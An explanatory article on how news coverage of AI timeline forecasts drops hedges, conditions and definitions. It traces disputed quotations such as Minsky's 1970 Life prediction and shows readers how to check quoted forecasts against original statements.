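# Press coverage of AI forecasts: how quotation and paraphrase change what experts said, and how to check

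## What an AI forecast says and how it becomes a news story

An AI forecast is a statement that a defined event in AI development will happen by a certain date, with a stated or implied probability. Most people learn of these forecasts from news reports, which shorten, quote and reword them, and sometimes change what they mean. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to outdo top human experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028. They also thought that AI good enough to replace a company's human AI researchers would "likely" arrive during 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The headline above these forecasts was "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

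An intelligence explosion is the runaway progress that might follow once AI takes over AI research. The headline alone makes the forecast sound nearly certain, but the full text includes odds, an assumption and two separate milestones, which are the events being forecast. The authors, who belong to a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, published the headline themselves, with no journalist involved.

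### The parts of a forecast

A complete forecast has six parts: who is speaking, which milestone they mean and how they define it, the date, the probability, any conditions, and the day they made the forecast.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives all six. The speakers are a standing panel of AI experts and a separate group of superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting events. The milestone is reached when more than half the panel agrees that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means a system on sale to the public that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human's cost. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance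 of reaching the milestone before 2100 and, if that happens, a median date of 2050.

The institute drops that "if" in its own heading, which has most experts expecting AGI before 2100, "with a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". But half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's chance of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%, and it reaches 50% only in the later 2050s. (This is rough arithmetic, since it combines the medians of two questions that many people answered.) The shorter version then reappears in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article about whether anyone can score AGI forecasts. Its opening summary carefully reproduces the panel's definition but gives the date as 2050, without the 80%.

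Lee's main complaint is that the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its October 2026 list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027" but didn't define AGI. It is hard to see how anyone will judge that prediction right or wrong. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser quotes a Google vice president, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which would mean the prediction came true years before Benaich made it. Musser also quotes Joscha Bach, a pioneer of AGI research, who holds that a truly intelligent system would learn far more from far less.

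Even attributing a forecast to a single team can leave unclear whose forecast it is. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's January 2026 median for AGI was the end of 2030 and Eli Lifland's was the start of 2035, so "the group's forecast" could mean either.

The date of a forecast is the easiest part to lose, because readers assume it is the date of the news story. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), published in October, reported a revision that Kokotajlo had made in January. But in April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) had moved the three forecasters' dates earlier. Similarly, PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* described survey answers that researchers had given in 2023 as released "this month".

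### Mode and median

Date and probability need more care than the other parts, because a forecaster rarely has one date in mind. Take an invented expert who spreads the chances of AGI like this:

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that AGI has arrived by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% | 18% |
| 2028 | 14% | 32% |
| 2029 | 11% | 43% |
| 2030 | 9% | 52% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 28% | 80% |
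| Later or never | 20% | |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2027. The median is the date by which the expert gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. The cumulative probability is 43% at the end of 2029 and 52% at the end of 2030, so the median falls in 2030, around October if the probability is spread evenly across the year. The mode is earlier than the median because the early years are individually the most likely, but the many later years together hold a lot of the probability.

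A reporter could truthfully write that 2027 is this expert's most likely year for AGI. Three other headlines would also be true: "Expert gives even odds of AGI by late 2030", "AGI unlikely by end of 2027, expert says" (the expert puts the chance at only 18%), and "One-in-five chance that AGI is not here by 2040". These would leave very different impressions, and a writer who wants to alarm or soothe readers can choose among them without writing anything false. But "Expert predicts AGI in 2027" would misreport the forecast, because the expert thinks that prediction is 82% likely to be wrong.

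The same table can also lead to reports of a change that never happened. If one reporter prints the mode in spring and another prints the median in autumn, the expert's AGI forecast appears to have slipped by three years, even though the expert has not changed any numbers. Something similar happened to Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). The title year of their scenario, *AI 2027*, was their mode, and their medians were later. The AI Futures Project lists several outlets that compared the old mode with newer figures of another kind.

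Leaving out the last row also distorts the forecast. If the reporter counts only the futures in which AGI arrives by 2040, which total 80%, the halfway point is 40% and the median moves earlier, to 2029. The expert panel's 2050 is a median of this sort.

### From the statement to the reader

A forecast usually begins as a talk, an interview, a post or a paper. The earliest full record of it is the original statement. Somebody then makes a shorter version, such as a press release, a blog summary or an edited interview. A reporter writes an article from that version, and someone else often writes the headline. Other outlets rewrite the article, and many readers see the rewrite as a screenshot on social media or a line in an AI-generated summary. Each person tends to work from the version just before theirs, so anything omitted early is usually missing from later versions.

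A forecast can lose its caveats before any reporter sees it. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) compares two texts that the Forecasting Research Institute published about the same survey, which asked when AI would beat a benchmark of forecasting skill. In its blog summary, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" because their median date was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. In the full report, it added that many forecasters doubted what such a win would mean, partly because the human baseline dates from 2024 and many of the questions favour machines with good data. The blog summary mentioned that people debate the significance of the milestone but left out these reasons. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but readers can check its claim by comparing the two texts.

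A remark from October 2026 passed through two newspapers in a few days. Ben Cohen of *The Wall Street Journal* interviewed Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Kanchwala rewrote the profile for an Indian newspaper in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. On timing, the only words Kanchwala quotes are "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer". The window of two to three years appears outside the quotation marks.

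Other outlets reported that window with varying certainty. InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ* (2026) links to Cohen's interview and reports that AGI may appear in two to three years. Hunt (2026) used the unhedged headline *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* above a description in which AGI "may arrive". *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026), from 24matins, reports in its headline that Hassabis forecasts AGI "as early as 2028", but its text uses "could" and gives 2029 as a second possibility. On 25 October, 程 (2026) opened *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* with a sentence in quotation marks stating that AGI will fully arrive within two to three years, which turned a paraphrase into a quotation and "may" into "will". Only the interview can show how firmly Hassabis spoke.

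The reports also differ on the milestone. Hassabis has proposed testing for AGI by training a system on old science and seeing whether it can repeat Einstein's work. Kanchwala gives 1911 as the cutoff for the training material and general relativity as the target, while 程 gives a cutoff before 1901 and the 1905 papers as the target. Hassabis may well have described the test both ways on different occasions.

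Rewriting can also add information. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Shanghai outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), compares the new window with Hassabis's earlier ones. In April he gave a very good chance within five years, and in June he said three to five years, give or take one. The article gives the day of each forecast, which most of the other versions leave out.

Four terms describe what a writer can do with an expert's words. A direct quotation reproduces them exactly, inside quotation marks. A selective quotation is also accurate, but it omits other words that change the meaning. For example, a reporter could quote the prediction by Lifland and colleagues that their AI-researcher milestone "will likely arrive at some point in 2027" but omit the assumption about a slowdown that comes right after it. A paraphrase is the reporter's own wording, without quotation marks. An attributed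 view is a belief or motive that a report assigns to an expert, whether or not the expert expressed it. The summary's word "bullish" is an example, because the superforecasters had given only a date.

Of these changes, only selective quotation is a fault in itself. News has to be short, and a headline containing the panel's full definition of AGI would be unreadable. A change is a distortion, whatever the writer intended, if it would leave a reader believing something different about one of the six parts. Otherwise it is just shortening. Kanchwala's "Within Three Years" loses little more than the near end of the window, so it is shortening. The invented quotation marks in 程's opening are a distortion because they change both the probability and what the speaker is on record as having said.

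Whether a paraphrase misleads can depend on how much of the text the reader sees. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues against the November forecast and reports its 35–65% range correctly. The next sentence begins "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027". Readers of the whole paragraph see the odds, but readers who see only that sentence in a screenshot get a flat prediction. They also get a higher milestone than the one forecast, since the forecasters use "superintelligence" for AI vastly beyond human level. It is hard to blame Tadepalli much, given the headline the forecasters chose.

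### The forecasts in circulation

The forecasts that reach the press are made in quite different ways. In surveys, many researchers answer the same questions once. In panels, the same people answer again at intervals. Models extrapolate from trends in computing power or in the tasks AI can complete, usually combined with the modellers' judgement. Prediction markets pool the bets of anyone who takes part. Company leaders mostly just give a number in an interview. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field for the research organisation RAND. Its figures, with some later ones, show how far apart the forecast dates are.

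| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Made in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, by survey | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 (median) | 2023 | Sarma and colleagues |
| The same survey | Full automation of labour | 2116 (median) | 2023 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Expert panel | AGI, as the panel defines it | 2050 (median, if before 2100) | April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
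| Prediction markets and computing-power models | AGI, definitions vary | 2030s | Early 2026 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Leaders of AI laboratories, among others | AGI, definitions vary | Within one to four years | Early 2026 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Kokotajlo, using a model | A company would sooner lose its software engineers than its AI coders | Mid-2028 (median) | April 2026 | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
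| Hassabis, in an interview | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years (paraphrase) | October 2026 | Kanchwala |

Part of the spread comes from differing definitions. The two survey rows are 69 years apart but describe similar-sounding milestones, which even specialists can confuse. Sarma and colleagues, for example, write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment, whereas AI Impacts, which ran the survey, defined it as the point when machines "could be built" to do any occupation better and more cheaply. Definitions do not explain all of the spread, however. The RAND review found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

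A reporter also can't ensure accuracy by choosing the more cautious source. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd assessed near-term progress, so the comparison doesn't show whose dates for AGI will prove accurate.

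Forecasters also change their dates quickly. Lifland and colleagues revised theirs mainly because METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported on how much AI was speeding up research at the developer Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given their AI-researcher milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collected other revisions from the same fortnight, including one by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. He also included a section on the many sceptics who had not been persuaded.

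## Finding the original statement behind a famous prediction

People who doubt a new AI forecast often point to old ones that failed. A common example is from 1970, when *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it. Lists of failed predictions still include the quotation, often without his denial, and checking it requires going back to sources from 1970.

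### How to trace a quotation

The same steps work for almost any quoted prediction:

1. Find the earliest printing. Search for a short, unusual phrase, since whole sentences tend to change as people copy them, and follow each citation back until one leads to a dated page.
2. Look for a recording, or for a text that the speaker wrote. Without either, the quotation is only as good as the reporter.
3. Read the surrounding passage, and preferably the whole piece.
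4. Look for a denial or correction, and find out when the speaker made it.
5. Check the reporter's other facts, starting with easy ones such as names.
6. Compare the quotation with what the speaker said elsewhere at about the same time.
7. Grade the quotation.

| Grade | When it applies | What to do with the quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A recording or the speaker's own text has the words, and the context doesn't change their meaning | Use it, with its date |
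| Out of context | The words are genuine, but the text around them changes the forecast | Use it with the missing part |
| Disputed | A reporter printed the words, the speaker denies them, and no record settles the matter | Use it only with the denial |
| Unsupported | Nobody can show when or where the speaker said it | Leave it out |

The grade applies only to the quotation. A reporter can easily misquote someone who really was wrong about AI.

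Even when nobody disputes a quotation, reading the whole source can be surprising. In November 2026 the blogger Jeff Kaufman read a 1960s paper by the mathematician I. J. Good, after only ever seeing one paragraph of it cited. In that paragraph, Good calls the first "ultraintelligent machine" the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. Kaufman reports in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) that the paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Readers who know only the famous paragraph would be unlikely to guess that Good wanted the machine built soon.

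### Minsky in *Life* magazine

The earliest printing is easy to find in the 20 November 1970 issue of *Life*, in "Meet Shaky, the First Electronic Person", an article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach (1970) writes that Minsky "recently told me with quiet certitude" that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. Within months it would reach genius level, and a few months after that its powers would be "incalculable".

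The article may be the only record of this conversation. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the originals of many early forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, cites no tape or transcript.

The text around the quotation already casts some doubt on the date. Darrach's next sentence describes a nervous smile at his own "instant credulity", as if he had fallen for a clever piece of science fiction. He then asked other AI researchers about the timetable. Many thought it "somewhat wishful", and "give us 15 years" was a common answer, although all of them agreed that such a machine would come. Readers of *Life* therefore learned that Minsky's colleagues doubted the date, which readers of the bare quotation do not. (Even Muehlhauser's long extract leaves out the smile, and has the machine "able to" educate itself where *Life* printed "begin to". The slip is harmless,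 but it is a good reason to open the scan.)

Muehlhauser quotes three accounts of Minsky's denial. According to Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI, Minsky "vehemently denied" the statement when he saw it in print and issued a letter denouncing the article. Pamela McCorduck, in her history of AI, mentions "a long rebuttal and denial of quotations attributed to him". In an interview in a 1997 book, Minsky called the quotation "made up".

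The timing of the denial matters because by 1997 the forecast had plainly failed, which gave Minsky a good reason to disown it. But when the article came out, the deadline was still years away, so he can't have been covering up a failure, though the number may have embarrassed him in front of colleagues. The letter seems to have vanished, and Muehlhauser ends his study by asking whether anyone still has a copy. Without it, nobody can tell whether Minsky rejected the whole forecast or mainly the number of years.

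The most damaging testimony about Darrach comes from Bertram Raphael, whom the article names as one of the robot project's three leaders. Darrach opens by describing a demonstration in which he follows the robot down a corridor at about four miles an hour, watches it look into one room after another, and gets gooseflesh as it works out how to push a ramp up to a platform, climb it and knock off a block. But Raphael told McCorduck that the team was changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and "never demonstrated anything for him". He also said that many of the direct quotations were "imaginary or completely out of context".

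If Raphael is right, Darrach invented an entire scene, which is far worse than tidying up a sentence. But Raphael worked at Stanford and Minsky at MIT, so Raphael's account is evidence about Darrach's habits and can't show what Minsky said. Raphael was also hardly neutral, since McCorduck reports that the whole AI community felt it was the victim of "outright lies".

Some of the article's errors can be confirmed without a witness. Darrach calls Alan Turing "Ronald Turing" and spells the robot's name "Shaky" throughout, although its makers spelled it "Shakey". He also writes that the robot, with "the right devices" and some advance programming, could roam the moon for months, gathering rocks and laying bridges over crevices. According to Crevier, it could "barely negotiate straight corridors". The mistakes in the names suggest only that Darrach and the magazine's editors were careless. The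 moon passage is more relevant to the Minsky quotation because it shows Darrach exaggerating what AI could do.

Minsky was optimistic about AI. In 1961 he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". At a panel discussion that year, he thought it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM computer of the day could match people in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. In a 1967 book, he wrote that he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm".

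Minsky also liked to provoke. Horgan (2026), in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”*, recalls that while he was preparing to interview Minsky in 1993, a former associate warned him about Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances" and advised him to use a remark only if Minsky said it three times. Minsky could easily have said "three to eight years" offhand, and Darrach could have described it as "quiet certitude".

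Still, the earlier statements don't closely match the one in *Life*. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the 1967 forecast gives a date in the 1990s, while the *Life* forecast gives one between 1973 and 1978. Minsky would have had to bring the date forward by about two decades in three years.

Minsky's later account of his views doesn't help much either. In the 1997 interview he said he had believed in "realism", which he illustrated with a remark by his fellow AI pioneer John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take "from four to four hundred years". McCarthy's first known version of this remark is from 1977, and the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing it is from 1981. Minsky also recalled advising the makers of the film *2001* that computers of that year would speak well but probably not understand much of what they said. That view is more cautious than the one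 he published in 1967, so he may have remembered himself as more careful than he was.

The evidence supports a grade of "disputed". A named reporter published the words in a major magazine, and they were not wildly out of character for Minsky, so "unsupported" is too harsh. But Minsky denied them, apparently at once, and a leader of the project at the centre of the article accused the reporter of inventing quotations and events. The exact words seem more likely than not to be unreliable. A writer can safely say that *Life* attributed the forecast to Minsky and that he denied making it.

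### What Simon wrote

Herbert Simon, another founder of AI research, did write the other often-quoted prediction, that machines would "within twenty years" be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser dates the passage to 1960. Lists of predictions usually date it to 1965, the year of Simon's book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, which moves the deadline from 1980 to 1985.

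Simon's sentence begins with "Technologically". In the next, which begins with "Economically", he wrote that people would keep "their greatest comparative advantage" in areas including some manual work in rough surroundings, driving earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving that can't be reduced to a routine, and services that depend on meeting face to face. He expected people to do somewhat less of an organisation's daily work and somewhat more maintenance of the system that did it.

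Comparative advantage is the economic principle that people and machines should each do the work at which they are relatively best. Suppose that in a day a machine can check 100 invoices or dig two trenches, while a person can check ten invoices or dig one trench. The machine is better at both jobs. But every trench the machine digs leaves 50 invoices unchecked, compared with ten for the person. As long as machines are scarce, it makes sense to give them the invoices and leave the trenches to people.

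Muehlhauser concludes that, in context, it isn't clear Simon was predicting anything like human-level AI. The jobs Simon left to people give this reading some support, since they sound like jobs he expected machines to do badly. But as the example shows, people can keep a comparative advantage in some work even when machines can do all of it, so the second sentence doesn't negate the first. Simon predicted what machines would be able to do by a certain date, and no such machines existed by then.

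The context matters more for understanding what Simon thought would happen to workers. He expected a shift in who did what, but someone who reads the famous sentence alone will probably assume he expected machines to take over everyone's job. The quotation is therefore sound evidence that Simon overestimated technical progress, but citing it as a forecast of mass unemployment takes it out of context.

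### Old quotations in new lists

Both lines are still repeated. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a searchable website, marks forecasts as open or "falsified". Its entry for Minsky's 1970 line gives the source as an interview in *Life* and the deadline as 1978, but leaves out the denial. Its entry for Simon leaves out the work he reserved for people, as does *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, an online appendix meant to help students calibrate their expectations of current forecasts.

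Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, a list from August 2026, exists in several versions. One version notes that Minsky "later disputed" the quotation, while another gives the three-to-eight-year forecast as fact.

This kind of copying has gone on for years. In 2021, Mind Matters' *Failed Prophecies of the Big “AI Takeover” Come at a Cost* copied the *Life* line from a timeline in *Slate*, so its readers were at least three steps from Darrach's interview. *This week in The History of AI at AIWS.net* calls the robot "Shakey the Dog" and reports that Minsky "further added" a remark about computers keeping people as pets. In *Life*, that remark comes pages later, where Minsky discusses what might happen if computers ever got control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

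American Heritage (2001) printed the remark about pets as "Within 10 years computers won't even keep us as pets" and dated it to 1967. This looks like the *Life* quotation with a different year and an added deadline. Minsky may have said this version too, but it is unsupported until someone finds the occasion on which he said it.

The case against Minsky is only slightly weaker without the *Life* quotation, because his 1967 forecast is genuine and also failed. But the Archive quotes that forecast as "Within a generation the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved", joining the beginning of Minsky's sentence to its end without marking the gap. The compilers also count "a generation" as exactly 30 years, which gives a deadline of 1997. The meaning survives, but a reader would not know that the deadline is theirs.

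Simon's record as a forecaster rests on more than the twenty-year line. In a 1957 talk he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. Critics were using that talk against the field long before the current boom. In 1983 The New York Review of Books dismissed the claims of a new book about intelligent machines by quoting another passage from the talk, as published by Simon and Allen Newell in 1958. Simon's thoughts on comparative advantage also hardly affect Silva's argument in *We Have Been Here Before*, which uses the twenty-year line to argue that bold predictions redirect money and careers and cause real losses when they fail.

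A list of missed deadlines is weak evidence that AI experts have *always* been wrong. It can't show how often experts miss, because it leaves out everyone who was right, including those who said that AI would take a long time. The compilers at Keenable acknowledge that their list is "a curated sample, not a census". Such lists can also treat a probability as a definite prediction. Good said that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" in the twentieth century, and the Archive marks his statement as falsified. But someone who gives an event a 60% chance also gives a 40% chance that it won't happen.

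Many early experts were cautious. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. When Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually do, John Pierce, who ran research at Bell Labs, asked, "Will I live so long?" In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% put human-level machines more than 50 years away.

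Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. One collection of published forecasts has only three from individuals between 1971 and 1992. In 1982 *Fortune* opened an article by asking whether researchers were on "the threshold of a breakthrough", then spent most of it on how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. Muehlhauser suspects the opening was meant only to draw readers in. In 1984, senior researchers introduced the term "AI winter" to warn their own field about what inflated expectations might bring.

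Better evidence against the forecasters comes from examining many predictions together. Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that the experts contradicted one another and that their predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. The most common forecast put AI 15 to 25 years away. These findings are a serious reason to distrust any single expert's date, and they don't depend on the Minsky interview.

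But it can't show that experts' forecasts are always too early, and the sample may be unrepresentative. Muehlhauser looked at 65 forecasts in a collection that contractors assembled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Sotala worked. About 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, or people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The contractors also gathered much of the material without seeing the originals, and when Muehlhauser checked original sources on this subject, he often found that later accounts had misreported them.

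## Checking a direct quotation for what was left out

A reader who has the original statement can check in about a minute whether the words in quotation marks match it. Selective quotation takes longer to spot because every quoted word is accurate. The omitted part is usually one of five things.

| Missing piece | What to look for in the transcript | What may give it away in the article |
|---|---|---|
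| A hedge | "Might", "I think" or a second, later date, often in the next sentence | The quotation stops right after the date |
| A condition or definition | "If" or "depends", usually before the forecast | The quotation starts mid-sentence, or the article never defines AGI |
| The interviewer's question | A definition, date or assumption that the interviewer supplied | A short answer that relies on "it", "that" or "yes" |
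| The second half of the answer | "But", "now" or a return to the subject a minute or two later | One short quotation from a long interview, with no link to it |
| The tone | Laughter, exaggeration or a comparison | A colourful phrase of a few words |

### Hinton on radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference that people should stop training radiologists. He predicted that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", which he called "completely obvious". Then he added, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." The podcast Data Skeptic and a physician writing in The New Republic both include the ten-year figure. Boys Who Cried AI's *Geoffrey Hinton*, an entry in an online archive of failed predictions, leaves it out and gives the predicted date as 2021.

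The archive's entry doesn't show the cut, because the quotation ends at a full stop and so doesn't need an ellipsis. The New Republic's version does have an ellipsis, but a near-verbatim copy of the passage in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* suggests that this cut is harmless, since it removes only his reason, which was that software could get much more experience than a doctor. An ellipsis is worth checking, but checking ellipses would miss the harmful cut in the archive's entry.

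Hinton seems to have meant the hedge in his five-year forecast. In a magazine profile that someone copied into a forum on the radiology site AuntMinnie, he repeats the forecast and adds that it "might" be ten years, with the stress on "might".

Restoring the ten-year hedge helps Hinton only a little, because he admitted his mistake in May 2025, 18 months before the ten years ran out. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he told The New York Times he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* adds his view that AI is making radiologists "a whole lot more efficient" instead of replacing them.

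It is less clear how badly the prediction itself failed, because Hinton had combined it with advice to stop training radiologists. Gans, an economist who was in the audience, separates the two. The advice turned out to be terrible. Gans cites figures collected by the writer Deena Mousa showing that in 2025 American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts, and radiologists earned $520,000 on average, over 48% more than in 2015.

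But job numbers don't show whether software reads scans better than people do, which is presumably what Hinton was predicting. Mousa found that most radiology models look for a single condition in a single type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a modest part of a day's work. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, however, said in an interview that the podcaster Lex Fridman published as *Transcript for Jensen Huang* that computer vision became superhuman around 2020. He argued that the number of radiologists still grew because faster scan reading let hospitals treat more patients. If Huang is right, Hinton's technical prediction came true early and only his advice was wrong.

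The archive counts the prediction as incorrect mainly because there are now more American radiologists, which is evidence about a different forecast. AuntMinnie's summary similarly misreports Hinton as predicting that AI would do "all of the things radiologists can do". Hinton is partly responsible for these misreadings, since he told people to stop training radiologists.

### Huang's five years

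A condition usually comes before the forecast it limits, so a writer can easily lose it by starting the quotation late or putting only the date in a headline. In March 2024 Huang gave much the same conditional forecast twice, first at Stanford University, where he was asked how long it would take to create computers that think like people. Nellis (2024), in *Nvidia CEO says AI could pass human tests in five years*, reported for Reuters that AGI could, "by some definitions", arrive in as little as five years. Huang was defining AGI as the ability to pass every test that anyone could list.

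Nellis adds that Huang thought AGI might be much further away by other definitions, because scientists still disagree about how to describe the way human minds work. SIEPR's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (2024), an account from the Stanford institute that hosted the talk, also reports that he wasn't sure whether AI could mimic the human mind. Nellis kept the condition in the opening sentence with only three words.

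Later that month, Huang spoke to reporters at Nvidia's own conference. "If we specified AGI to be something very specific, a set of tests", he said, suggesting that software might do 8% better than most people on them, "I believe we will get there within 5 years." Kamps quotes the whole sentence in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Says AGI Is 5 Years Away* and explains that Huang won't make a prediction unless the questioner defines AGI. The headline omits the definition, at least as the news site Slashdot ran it. Kamps also says Huang seemed bored with the subject, partly because he "finds himself misquoted a lot".

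The headline of Basheer (2024), *'AGI Will be a Reality by 2029' Says Nvidia's CEO*, omits the condition and "I believe", replaces five years with a calendar year, and puts the result in quotation marks. None of the other three accounts contains such a sentence. Basheer also places the remarks in Huang's keynote speech, while Kamps reports that he made them to the press. The quotation is unsupported unless someone finds the sentence in a recording.

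Restoring a definition can make the speaker easier to criticize. Once readers know that Huang meant passing tests such as the bar exam, they can object that this isn't AGI, as several commenters on Kamps's article did.

Press coverage has also left out a definition given by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In August 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him when AI would be roughly human-level. Amodei replied that "it depends on the thresholds" and described a model that would seem like "a generally well-educated human" to someone who talked to it for an hour or so. He thought that "could happen in two or three years" unless companies or governments slowed progress for the sake of safety.

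Dario Amodei said that AI "could" seem well educated for an hour. In *Hype, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, the podcasters who love him*, the prominent AI critic Marcus shortens this to a claim that AGI "would come in 2-3 years". This changes "could" to "would", and AGI is a higher bar than seeming well educated for an hour. Marcus's main complaint is that interviewers let such claims pass, but he also prints Amodei's answer at length, so readers can see the difference.

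The words that define a term sometimes come at the end of the sentence. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, quotes a January 2025 blog post in which Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, said he was "confident we know how to build AGI". The sentence continues "as we have traditionally understood it", a vague phrase that still limits the claim. Even without those words, Altman was claiming only to know how to build AGI, so it would be wrong to report that OpenAI had built it.

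### "I think we've achieved AGI"

When Huang appeared on Fridman's podcast in March 2026, it was Fridman who defined AGI, as an AI that could "essentially do your job", by which he meant starting, growing and running a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. He called this definition "ridiculous" and asked whether such an AI was 5, 10, 15 or 20 years away. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI."

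Fridman asked whether an AI could really run such a company. Huang thought it possible, and pointed out that "you said a billion, and you didn't say forever". He imagined an AI agent creating a simple app that a few billion people used for 50 cents before the business folded. Two billion people paying 50 cents each would bring in a billion dollars. Less than two minutes after announcing AGI, he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

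Printing only Huang's two short sentences leaves out the question and the second half of his answer. A reader can spot the omission from the word "it", since "it's now" means nothing until we know what "it" is. Tom's Guide's *'I think we've achieved AGI'* introduces the answer as a reply to a question about when AGI might arrive, then explains AGI as AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a wide range of work, a far more demanding milestone than Fridman's. One short-lived hit app wouldn't meet the "natural minimum bar" for AGI that Kahn quotes from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who helped popularise the term: an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people typically can.

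The Tom's Guide article also links Huang's claim to AI that could "run an entire multi-trillion-dollar company". Huang had just put the odds of agents building Nvidia, itself a multi-trillion-dollar company, at zero.

Other writers kept the definition but attributed it to the wrong person. TechSpot describes Fridman as commenting on "Huang's definition", and Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, writes that Huang "defined the word himself". This mistake makes Huang look slippery, as if he had invented an easy test and then announced that AI had passed it, when playing along with an interviewer's hypothetical would make him look careless at worst.

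Kahn's article gets nearly all of this right. It credits the definition to Fridman, includes the remark about a billion, and ends with the zero percent figure. But the headline omits "I think", and a photo caption puts quotation marks around "AGI has already been achieved", which isn't in Fridman's transcript. Readers who see only the headline and caption get the claim without its qualifications.

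The transcript may contain errors too, as Fridman warns. It says "Open-Claude" where the two men are almost certainly discussing OpenClaw, the AI agent program that Kahn names. When a single word matters, it is safer to listen to the recording.

None of this shows that Huang doubted AGI had arrived. In September 2026 he declared on X that OpenAI's new model, Astra, had achieved it, and Roytburg notes that he didn't mention the billion-dollar benchmark in the post. (She also reports that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI, which is a fair question because Huang sells the chips.) A writer who wants to show that Huang thinks AGI is here should cite that post instead of the podcast.

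### Figures of speech and jokes

Hinton also compared radiologists to Wile E. Coyote, the cartoon character, when he has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. Taken literally, this means the profession was already doomed in 2016. But the comparison has no date or probability, so nobody can score it as a forecast. A reporter who quotes it should include the five-year and ten-year timeframes Hinton gave.

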